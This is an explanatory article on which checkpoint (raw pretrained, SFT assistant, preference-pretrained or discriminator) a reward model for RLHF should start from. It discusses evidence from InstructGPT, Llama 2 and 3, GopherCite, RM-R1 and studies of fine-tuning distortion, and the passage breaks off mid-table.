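# Which checkpoint a language-model reward model should start from

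## How a language model is turned into a reward model

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to read a prompt and a response and output a numerical score instead of text. The score estimates how much people would like the response. AI companies use these scores to train chat assistants. An assistant may write a million responses during training, which is far too many to pay people to read, so developers collect human judgments on a smaller set, train a reward model on them, and use its scores for the rest.

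Training a reward model starts from the saved weights of an existing language model, called the starting checkpoint. Developers usually have several kinds to choose from. The papers behind the standard recipe cover this choice in a few sentences. Whether it deserves more thought depends on how much of the original network remains after retraining.

### The training pipeline

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI developed it for summarizing Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended it to instructions in general and produced the InstructGPT models.

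The process starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. OpenAI pretrained its summarization models on 200 to 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but nothing in its training favoured helpful answers over unhelpful ones.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers gather demonstrations, which are responses written or chosen as examples to imitate, and train the pretrained model to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Meta reports in *Llama 2* (2023) that it stopped at 27,540 demonstrations. By then the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with those its annotators wrote, and the company judged that the annotators' time would be better used on comparisons.

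Developers train the reward model on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the one a person preferred. To collect comparisons quickly, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between 4 and 9 responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

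Finally they optimize the policy, the language model that writes the responses. It normally begins as a copy of the SFT model. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity that Stiennon and colleagues maximize is

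R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, and π and π_SFT the probabilities that the current policy and the original SFT model give to y. The second term is a penalty. It grows as the policy moves away from the SFT model, and it discourages text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05.

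Best-of-N sampling, a simpler use of the same scores, draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't change any weights, although Meta then fine-tuned its models on the selected responses.

In practice, the later stages repeat. Meta gathered comparisons in weekly batches and retrained its reward models as it went, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the policy's responses differ from those in the old comparisons. Each round also adds checkpoints that a later reward model could start from.

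### From next-token prediction to a score

At every token position, the last layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a list of d numbers computed from that token and all the tokens before it. In OpenAI's summarization model with 6.7 billion parameters, d is 4,096. One further layer, the unembedding, turns the hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and from those scores the model predicts what comes next. The conversion alters only this end of the network:

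1. Remove the unembedding layer and leave everything beneath it as it was.
2. Attach a reward head, a linear layer with a single output. If h is the hidden state, the score is w · h + b, where the d weights in w and the bias b are new.
3. Run the prompt and the response through the network as one sequence, and apply the head to the hidden state of the last token, usually a marker for the end of the text. No earlier position has the complete response behind it.
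4. Train all the weights, old and new, on the comparisons.

Only the score at the last token is meaningful, because the training loss does not use the head's outputs at earlier tokens. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, shows the head's output at each token of one summary. The values ran from −4.87 at the first token to 0.65 at the end marker, and nearly all those before the end marker were negative.

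The loss comes from a model of paired contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a positive strength p_i, and i beats j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the derivation in full. Write each strength as e^r, so that r can be any number, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the winner's strength. What remains is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)), which is the logistic function σ applied to the difference between the scores. Training then maximizes the probability of the labels people actually gave. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, that means minimizing

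loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first response. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores had been equal, the probability would have been 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the labeler had chosen the other response, the probability of that label would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability of the labeler's choice. That is 0.27 for the original label and 0.73 for the reversed one, so the reversed label produces a larger gradient on the weights.

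The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 produce the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. The overall level of a reward model's scores is therefore arbitrary. When Huang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model from four random seeds, its average score varied with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, while its overall validation accuracy varied by 0.3 of a percentage point. To correct for this, OpenAI's teams shifted the scores so that demonstrations averaged zero before reinforcement learning began.

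### Why the start can matter when the head is random

The layer that produces the score is new and its weights start as random numbers, so the first scores carry no information about quality. Huang and colleagues draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), which is about 0.016 when d is 4,096. Stiennon and colleagues print 1/(d + 1). Huang and colleagues, going by the original code, call this a typo, but the two agree if the printed figure is a variance. If the entries of h are roughly 1 in size, the first scores stay within a point or two of zero however wide the network is.

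In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the head contains fewer than one in a million of the parameters, and it can only compute a weighted sum of the features in h. Those features initially come from the starting checkpoint. If some weighted sum of them already separates accurate summaries from inaccurate ones, training only has to find the weights. Otherwise, training has to change the layers below the head until one does, with only the comparisons to learn from.

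According to Lambert, reward models are most commonly trained for a single epoch, meaning one pass through the comparisons, because further passes risk overfitting. Stiennon and colleagues trained their larger reward model for one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, one twenty-fourth of the peak rate in pretraining. *Llama 2* reports the same rate for its 70-billion-parameter model and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the smaller ones, again for one epoch. Huang and colleagues used a lower rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, on 92,858 pairs in batches of 64. That comes to about 1,450 updates and at most 120 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the text used to pretrain OpenAI's summarization models. Such a short run seems unlikely to replace much of what the network already computes.

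One epoch of training is customary, but two can also work well, and that is still a short training run. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models under varied settings, and eight of the eighteen they list as best were trained for two epochs. A third epoch brought no strong benefit.

The random seed also affects the result. Stiennon and colleagues found that both the order of the data and the initial values of the head made a difference, so they trained with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the best result. In Huang and colleagues' runs, overall validation accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. If two starting checkpoints differ by that much with only one run each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

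PPO needs a value function, a network that estimates the final reward partway through a response. All three OpenAI-style pipelines described here start it from the reward model's weights, so the reward model's starting checkpoint can affect it too.

### The four candidate starts

The simplest starting point is the raw pretrained model. The most common is an assistant checkpoint, which has been through SFT and perhaps later preference or reinforcement training. Stiennon and colleagues and Meta both start from one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposes a third option, a model that has been through an intermediate stage of training on public votes and edits, called preference model pretraining. A fourth is a model trained to distinguish between sources of text, such as human demonstrations and model samples. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General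 Reward Models* (2025) develops a version that learns to distinguish between policies.

| Starting checkpoint | Training data before reward-model training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | Web pages, books and other general text | The pretrained models that Stiennon and colleagues took into SFT |
| Assistant checkpoint | General text, then demonstrations, sometimes also earlier comparisons or rewards | Stiennon and colleagues; *Llama 2* |
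| Model trained on public votes and edits | General text, then preference data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted Wikipedia vandalism | *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* |
| Model trained to tell text sources apart | General text, then responses whose labels follow from who or what wrote them | *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* |

Arguments about these candidates tend to run together three different things that a start might pass on.

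One thing a reward model takes from its starting checkpoint is knowledge of language and the world. It can hardly favour a correct proof over a flawed one if its network represents nothing about mathematics. All four candidates get most of this knowledge from pretraining, so it should differ more between model families than between the candidates. For example, Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small model that is strong at mathematics, reached 71.6% on their mathematics questions, while one built on a Llama model ten times the size reached 69.9%.

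A starting checkpoint may also have learned what a good response looks like, and the candidates differ in how well their training data teaches this. General text mixes good and bad writing without consistently labeling either. Demonstrations include good responses but no bad ones for comparison. Votes, edits and source labels all separate better responses from worse ones, but not quite as human labelers later will, because a popular answer may be wrong and a human-written one may be worse than the machine's.

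The last is a set of preferences that no one told the labelers to reward. Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and each family of reward models ranked text from its own base model somewhat higher than the other families did. This preference remained when they separated the reward models by training data.

We cannot tell from higher accuracy on human comparisons alone which of the three produced it, because even an unwanted bias raises accuracy if the labelers share it.

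### What accuracy on held-out comparisons measures

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, meaning the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%, but the practical ceiling can be well below 100% because people disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Accuracy also depends heavily on how much the two responses differ in quality. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs where annotators had called one response significantly better, and on 54.7% where they called the difference negligible or were unsure.

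In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) estimated that accuracy on several older test sets tops out at 60 to 70%. They built a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning from pairs of responses where the reason for preferring one can be checked, such as working code and the same code with a bug. Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, gives one correct response and three wrong ones in most of its six domains, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%, and uses largely unpublished human prompts. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

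Such accuracy is a proxy for what developers want, a better policy. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the *RewardBench 2* score and the quality of responses chosen by best-of-N sampling. The relationship was much weaker with PPO. They trained one policy from the Tulu family of open models against nine reward models from the same family. The reward models' benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, but the resulting policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on nine tasks.

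## Starting from the assistant's own checkpoint

The most common way to build a reward model is to copy an assistant model, replace its output layer and train the copy on comparisons. Two arguments support this, though neither favours the assistant checkpoint as clearly as its popularity suggests. The copy begins with the same knowledge as the model it will judge, and SFT has already taught it what an answer to an instruction looks like.

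### How the practice spread

Stiennon and colleagues started both the policy and the reward model from the same fine-tuned summarization model, which also wrote the first summaries for labelers to compare. They don't say why they started the reward model from it, but it was an obvious candidate because it already existed and had trained on the same kind of Reddit posts. Huang and colleagues kept this setup when they reproduced the work. NVIDIA first fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 2 model on instructions, then trained it as a reward model on Anthropic's public comparisons.

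In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind built GopherCite, a system that answers questions and backs each answer with a verbatim quotation from a web page. The policy was the 280-billion-parameter Gopher model after SFT, but the reward model started from a 7-billion-parameter Gopher model that had only been pretrained. Because DeepMind wanted to keep the policy close to the raw model, it ran SFT for only 60 steps on about 5,000 answers. Starting the reward model from an SFT checkpoint would therefore probably have changed little.

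Meta started both of its Llama 2 reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, from chat checkpoints and, unlike the earlier teams, explained why.

### Llama 2's shared-knowledge argument

The reason takes up three sentences of *Llama 2*. Starting from a chat checkpoint lets both models benefit from what pretraining taught, so the reward model "knows" what the chat model knows. Otherwise an information mismatch between the two "could result in favoring hallucinations", meaning confident false statements. To get from there to a choice of checkpoint, the argument needs four premises:

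1. A reward model can reward a true answer for being true only if its network represents the relevant fact.
2. Nearly all its facts come from the starting checkpoint, because a short run on comparisons teaches few new ones.
3. A copy of the chat model starts with the chat model's facts.
4. When the two models' facts differ, the reward model will sometimes score a false answer too highly, and training will then make such answers more common.

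Whether the fourth premise holds depends on which model lacks the fact. For example, GopherCite's test data includes a question about when the ship Hector reached Pictou, Nova Scotia. The answer is 15 September 1773.

Meta's argument is strongest when the policy has learned a fact, such as this date, that the reward model has not. Suppose the policy writes two responses, one giving only the correct date and the other giving a date in 1783 with a vivid paragraph about the voyage. The reward model cannot tell which date is correct, so it scores the responses on other qualities, such as detail and fluency. If the bare answer gets 0.4 and the vivid one 1.2, reinforcement learning pushes the policy away from a correct answer it already had. A reward model copied from the policy has also learned the date, and can at least learn to use it when scoring.

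Now suppose the reward model can identify the correct date but the policy can't, and the policy guesses correctly one time in ten. The reward model gives 2 to the right date, −1 to a wrong one and 0 to an admission of ignorance. A guess then earns 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7 on average, less than the 0 for an admission, so reinforcement learning favours the admission. The reward model's extra knowledge helps in this case. The reward model would encourage guessing only if admissions scored below −0.7, which might happen if labelers disliked them.

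Best-of-N sampling is riskier because it discards wrong guesses without penalizing them. Among 16 guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, and a reward model that has learned the date will pick it out. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the selected responses, as Meta did in its early rounds, they train it to state dates it hasn't learned. On a similar new question, it will still be wrong nine times in ten. Starting the reward model from the policy's checkpoint would not reliably prevent this. A reward model that also lacks the date would score all the guesses about the same, and the choice between a guess and an admission of ignorance would depend on style.

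The argument is therefore a good reason not to use a reward model that knows less than the policy, but a much weaker reason to avoid one that knows more. Meta did not strictly match knowledge in its own training. It drew candidate responses only from its 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller chat models on the selected ones, so the smaller models imitated answers from a model that probably knew more than they did.

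The third premise has a bigger gap. Meta says the shared knowledge comes from pretraining, but the raw pretrained Llama 2 also has that knowledge, and Meta's small set of demonstrations could not have added many facts. So the argument counts against starting from a weaker or unrelated model, but it gives little reason to prefer the chat model over the pretrained model it was built from.

*Llama 2* reports no experiment comparing starting checkpoints. Its appendix reports tests of two changes to the reward model's loss. Requiring a wider score gap when annotators strongly preferred one response raised helpfulness accuracy from 62.5% to about 63%, and an extra loss term for unsafe responses raised safety accuracy from 63.7% to 64.5%. Slides from a Stanford course repeat the argument that the reward model should know what the assistant knows, but describe the choice between a pretrained, an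 SFT and a post-RLHF checkpoint as open. Ouyang and colleagues had already noted, in an appendix, that pretrained and SFT starts gave them similar results.

### What fine-tuning has already taught

The other argument applies to the assistant but not to the pretrained model it was trained from. In his course slides, Lambert describes instruction tuning as teaching "the format", after which reward models learn to score quality. A pretrained model may follow a question with four more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. It hasn't been trained specifically to treat the text after a prompt as an attempt to answer it.

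SFT trains the model to answer prompts. In *Llama 2*, a special token separates each prompt from its answer, and the loss counts only the answer's tokens, so the model is trained only to predict a suitable answer from the prompt before it. The model also learns to produce an end marker when the answer is complete, and a reward model's score is usually read at that position later. Huang and colleagues warn that many developers also use the end marker as padding, so the loss ignores it and the resulting model often runs on without stopping.

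SFT datasets can also be large compared with those used for reward modeling. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on 116,722 human summaries, about a quarter more than the comparisons they had for the reward model. If the reward model had to learn what a summary is from those comparisons, fewer would be left for learning which summary is better.

A reward model may not need a strong notion of what makes an answer well-formed to rank well-formed answers. Both responses in a comparison usually come from models that already follow the format, and whatever the responses have in common cancels out of the loss. Starting from the SFT checkpoint should help most when comparisons are scarce, because there is less data from which to learn useful features, and during reinforcement learning, when the policy may produce badly formed responses of a kind that the comparisons didn't cover.

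### Shared blind spots

A reward model copied from the policy also inherits the policy's mistakes. If the policy associates the Hector with 1783 instead of 1773, the reward model starts with the same association, and its scores won't push the policy towards the correct date. A reward model with the same knowledge as the policy won't wrongly disagree with it, but it also can't correct the policy's mistakes.

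Meta used its own reward models as judges when it compared successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, and warned that these judges might favour Llama 2-Chat. When it repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2-Chat's advantage shrank, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

More recent evidence comes from chat models prompted to grade responses, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. Such a judge may give its own answers high marks because it is biased or because they are better, so *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a statistical model to adjust for quality. After the adjustment, the GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own responses higher, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own responses lower.

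The pattern extends to judges that read images as well as text. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every judge tested favoured its own output to some degree. When one Qwen-based model judged another's output, the bias was also positive in nine of the twelve pairings. LLaVA-1.5-13B tended to favour its own successors. Shared ancestry seems to matter in some model families, but it does not guarantee a bias.

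One possible explanation is that judges prefer text that they predict well. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and records the probability each judge assigns to each response to see how much of the family effect this explains. If predictability is the cause, a copy of the policy is a poor judge of the policy's samples, because it assigns high probability to most of them. A reward model no longer outputs those probabilities, but it starts training with the layers that computed them.

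The bias might also come from later training. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) looks at response style and post-training data as two ways to reduce it. If post-training data is an important cause, an assistant checkpoint would pass on more of the bias than a raw pretrained model from the same family.

The main reply to the objection is that all of this concerns prompted judges, while a reward model is trained further on thousands of human comparisons. Where the copied model shares a mistake with the policy, labelers can mark the mistaken response as worse, and this correction produces an especially large gradient if the model was confident in the mistake.

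GopherCite shows how much training on comparisons can help a reward model that is much weaker than the policy. Menick and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 comparisons. The policy, a 280-billion-parameter SFT model, was 40 times as large and had surely learned many facts that the reward model had not. On a set of factual questions, raters found the policy's first answer both plausible and supported by its quotation 50.4% of the time. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, that rose to 80.0%.

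The judge did not need most of those facts, however. Its input included the quotation for each answer, so it could check the answer against the quotation. To improve this skill, the team built 5,817 of the comparisons from a fact-checking dataset, in some cases by pairing a claim's real evidence with random sentences. But an answer can match its quotation and still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

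Comparisons can therefore correct a shared mistake if labelers can see it and it comes up often enough to learn from. They do little to correct errors that labelers don't check, such as a wrong date. The signal may also weaken as the policy improves. In *Llama 2*'s later batches, annotators rated a much larger share of pairs as nearly equal because both responses were now good. As a separate check, Meta scored its policies with a second reward model trained on public preference data. It had not seen the two models' scores diverge, and suggested that its regular model updates might be the reason.

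Malik and colleagues found earlier that families of reward models ranked text from their own base model somewhat higher, which suggests that training on comparisons does not entirely remove this preference. But this finding is about whole families, so it does not show that starting from a chat checkpoint is worse than starting from a pretrained one.

### Reward models that write a judgment first

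Some newer reward models keep the layer that predicts the next token instead of replacing it with a randomly initialized reward head. They use this layer to write an assessment of the responses that ends in a verdict or a score. *J1* (2025) describes this as the design common to generative reward models. The case for starting from an assistant checkpoint is much stronger for these models, because they have to follow instructions to produce any judgment.

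*RM-R1* (2025), by Chen, Li and colleagues, prompts the model to decide first whether a task is chat or reasoning. For chat, the model writes a list of weighted criteria and assesses both responses against them. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and then compares the responses with its own solution. In either case, it puts the letter of the response it judges better between two tags. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of +1 if the letter matches the human label and −1 otherwise.

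A raw pretrained model would have trouble getting started. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several judgments for the same comparison and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If none of the judgments contains a readable verdict, they all get −1 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. An instruction-following model usually writes a verdict from the beginning. A raw model might still work, but it would have to learn the format during training. *J4R* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning has drawn strong reasoning out of pretrained models on other tasks.

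Chen and colleagues compare two more promising starting checkpoints. One is Qwen 2.5 Instruct, an ordinary assistant model. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 8,700 written judgments from stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other is a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1. They applied reinforcement learning to this model directly. The table gives accuracy in percent on three benchmarks of preference judgments.

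| Size and start | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, instruct | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| 7 billion, reasoning | 80.1 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 69.2 |
| 14 billion, instruct | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| 14 billion, reasoning | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| 32 billion, instruct | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| 32 billion, reasoning | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

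On average, starting from the instruct checkpoint is clearly better than starting from the reasoning checkpoint at the smallest size, and the two are nearly equal at the largest. But at every size, the reasoning checkpoint does better on RM-Bench, which depends most on mathematics and code, and worse on RMB. The better choice therefore depends on what the reward model will have to judge. The two approaches also used different amounts and kinds of training data, so the difference in scores does not isolate the effect of the checkpoint.

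The 32-billion-parameter instruct model had much of its accuracy before any reward-model training. With only a prompt to judge, it scored 85.8% on RewardBench, and the full procedure raised that to 91.4%. Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) found the same thing while preparing their data for *R3*. They started with about 14,000 examples that had sound written explanations and removed every one that their smallest starting model, Qwen3-4B, judged correctly five times out of five without written reasoning, which left only about 4,000.

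The evidence is less clear on how much preparation a checkpoint needs before reinforcement learning. When Chen and colleagues skipped training on written judgments and applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter instruct model with the same prompt, it reached 90.8% on RewardBench, 0.6 points below the full procedure. But with the 14-billion-parameter model, the reward collapsed near the end of such a run. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports good results from reinforcement learning with no written judgments to imitate, and *JudgeLRM* (2025) turned to reinforcement learning because imitation alone was not enough. *J4R*, however, reports that on hard reasoning problems, judges trained only by reinforcement learning still guessed and often changed their verdict when the two responses swapped places.

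Written judgments do not remove the need for knowledge either. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A model trained without the written judgments prefers the longer list. The full RM-R1 model gives accuracy the largest weight and rejects that list, partly on the grounds that vision loss is untypical, though sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. The verdict matched the human label, so a judgment like this would earn the full reward in training despite the doubtful medical claim.

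### What recent reward models start from

Recent research often pairs a policy with a reward model from another family, despite the argument that the two should have matching knowledge. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences from several sources, including ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3. It also uses both versions of RM-R1 as baselines. The papers below, all from 2025, mostly start from models already trained for instruction following or reasoning.

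| Work | Output | Starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, instruct version | Written judgment and verdict | Qwen 2.5 Instruct, 7 to 32 billion parameters |
| Chen and colleagues, reasoning version | Written judgment and verdict | Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 7 to 32 billion parameters |
| Anugraha and colleagues | Written explanation and score | Qwen3-4B at the smallest size |
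| Malik and colleagues | Score only | Several, including Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
| *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* | Score only | A model trained to tell policies apart |

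## Starting from the raw pretrained model, and the view that the choice hardly matters

A raw pretrained model has nearly all the knowledge of the assistant built from it, so the argument in *Llama 2* supports starting from the pretrained model almost as well as starting from the assistant. Several large reward models start from a raw pretrained model. Another view is that the choice hardly matters, because training on comparisons erases most of the differences between starting checkpoints. The best-known support for this view is a remark in the appendix to the InstructGPT paper.

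### What InstructGPT's reward model started from

The final InstructGPT reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that Ouyang and colleagues had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, mostly of question answering and reasoning. They report this in the appendix, while the main text, like a common summary of the paper, describes the reward model as starting from the SFT model. They made this choice "mostly for historical reasons" and report similar results when starting from GPT-3 itself or from an SFT model.

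They give no table of the results and don't say whether "similar" refers to validation loss, accuracy or the policies trained afterwards. They also had plenty of training data. The training set had 33,207 prompts with 6 to 36 pairs each, which makes between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties. Pairs from the same prompt share responses, so they carry less information than the count suggests. Still, they could easily have missed an advantage that shows up only with a few thousand comparisons.

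The team trained the reward model for one epoch, and it quickly overfitted when trained for more. Changing the learning rate by up to half made little difference. They used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, because larger ones trained less stably and greatly increased the compute PPO needed. They used the same reward model for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, so even a reward model started from an SFT checkpoint would not have begun as a copy of the largest policy.

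Noise in the labels may also have hidden a difference. In a separate test, the team's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers whose data they were trained on, which is about how often labelers agreed with one another. That agreement rate puts the best possible accuracy between 73% and 84%. It would be 73% if labelers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if every pair was equally contentious. If the limit is near 73%, the reward models from all three starting checkpoints were already close to it and could hardly have differed.

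Later measurements contradict the null result. Malik and colleagues found that every post-trained Llama 8B checkpoint they tried was a better starting point than the raw model, and *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports significant variation when only the starting model changes.

### Llama 3 and other raw starts

A year after *Llama 2*, Meta switched to starting from the raw pretrained model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training the reward model "on top of the pre-trained checkpoint" and gives no reason for the choice.

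The order of the stages may partly explain Meta's choice. Meta trained the reward model first and then used it to select SFT data by best-of-N sampling, with 10 to 30 responses per prompt, so in the first round it had no new SFT checkpoint to start from. But Meta ran six rounds, and from the second onwards it had suitable chat checkpoints. By then it may have seen little to gain from them, since it trained each round's reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.

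Llama 3 also relied less on its reward model than InstructGPT did. Meta trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses comparisons directly instead of a reward model's scores. The reward model only selected and filtered responses, so Llama 3's success is not evidence that a reward model started from the raw pretrained model works well under reinforcement learning.

NVIDIA also trained reward models from raw pretrained models in 2024. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes one built on the 340-billion-parameter base model with only about 10,000 examples of human preference data. Its head had five outputs, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the model scored 92.0% on RewardBench. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports 88.8% for a reward model trained on the same data from the raw Llama 3 70B. Reward models trained from the same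 Llama model on three other public datasets scored at least 9.7 points lower.

So a large raw model doesn't need hundreds of thousands of comparisons to learn what an answer is, and the choice of data can matter a lot. But neither report compares starting from a raw model with starting from an assistant checkpoint on the same data, so an assistant checkpoint might have done even better.

### Why enough comparisons might erase the difference

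The argument that the choice washes out follows from the loss. Suppose a share p of labelers prefer response A to response B, and the reward model scores A higher by d. The expected loss on this pair is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The derivative of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, or d = log[p / (1 − p)]. If 73% of labelers prefer A, the best difference is about 1. This result doesn't depend on the starting checkpoint. Training adjusts all of the network's billions of weights, so the network should be able to reach the best difference from any reasonable start. A better start would only reduce the number of comparisons needed to get there.

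Meta saw something similar with another design choice. *Llama 2* slightly raised accuracy by training the reward model to score two responses further apart when the preference between them was strong. The improvement shrank as the data grew, and Meta dropped the wider gap for Llama 3.

One weakness of this view is that a single epoch at a low learning rate may end well before the model converges. A more serious one is that the loss determines score differences only for responses like those in the comparisons. Suppose the preferred response in every training pair is both more accurate and more confident in tone. A reward model that scores accuracy and one that scores tone can then reach the same loss, and the same accuracy on a test set from the same source. If a policy later learns to write confident falsehoods, the first will score them low and the second high. Which model training produces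 depends partly on how prominently the starting checkpoint already represented each feature.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far reward models with the same accuracy can diverge. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Within each set of 25, accuracy on held-out comparisons barely varied. At the largest size, it averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpfulness (0.6 points).

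They disagreed much more about which response was best. Given the same 16 samples from a policy, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Reward models rated a winner higher when they shared a pretrained model with the one that chose it. The comparisons and training method were the same throughout, so that gap came from the pretrained models.

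This effect should be smaller when the choice is between a raw model and its SFT version, because the two share a pretraining run and differ by a comparatively short stage of fine-tuning. They should therefore diverge less than two networks pretrained separately. Reward models also disagree somewhat when they start from the same checkpoint. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same data from one Gemma-2B-it checkpoint, whose scores for the same response differed by more than a constant offset.

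### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known account of how training can damage a good starting network. It concerns image classifiers, and compares training a whole pretrained network along with a new head to freezing the network and training only the head.

A small example like theirs shows the problem. Each input has two coordinates, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained layer computes x₁ + x₂, so the head only has to learn to multiply by 2. x₂ is zero in all the training data.

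- If only the head trains, it learns the factor 2 and the network is right everywhere.
- If both layers train at the same rate and the head starts at zero, the layer ends up computing 1.6x₁ + x₂ and the head multiplies by 1.25. The training data still comes out right, because 1.6 × 1.25 = 2. But the network now multiplies x₂ by 1.25 instead of 2.

The weight on x₂ never moved, because inputs with x₂ = 0 give it no gradient. The head adapted to a feature that had changed in only one direction. In a reward model, x₁ corresponds to the comparisons and x₂ to the unfamiliar responses that a policy may later produce.

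Across ten image datasets with a shift between training and test data, training the whole network gave 85% accuracy on familiar data and 59% on shifted data, while training only the head gave 83% and 66%. Training the whole network did better on shifted data when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was small. Kumar and colleagues recommended training the head first and then the whole network, which beat both methods. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that this only delays the distortion of the pretrained features, which in its experiments ended up comparable to that from ordinary fine-tuning.

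*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) looks for the same effect in reward models, starting from Gemma-2B-it and training on up to 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. Its own method keeps the original next-token layer beside the reward head and adds a small loss for predicting the preferred responses, so that the hidden states stay useful for generating text. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback and on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

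| Comparisons | Test set | Network frozen | Ordinary training | With text-prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Same collection | 62.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
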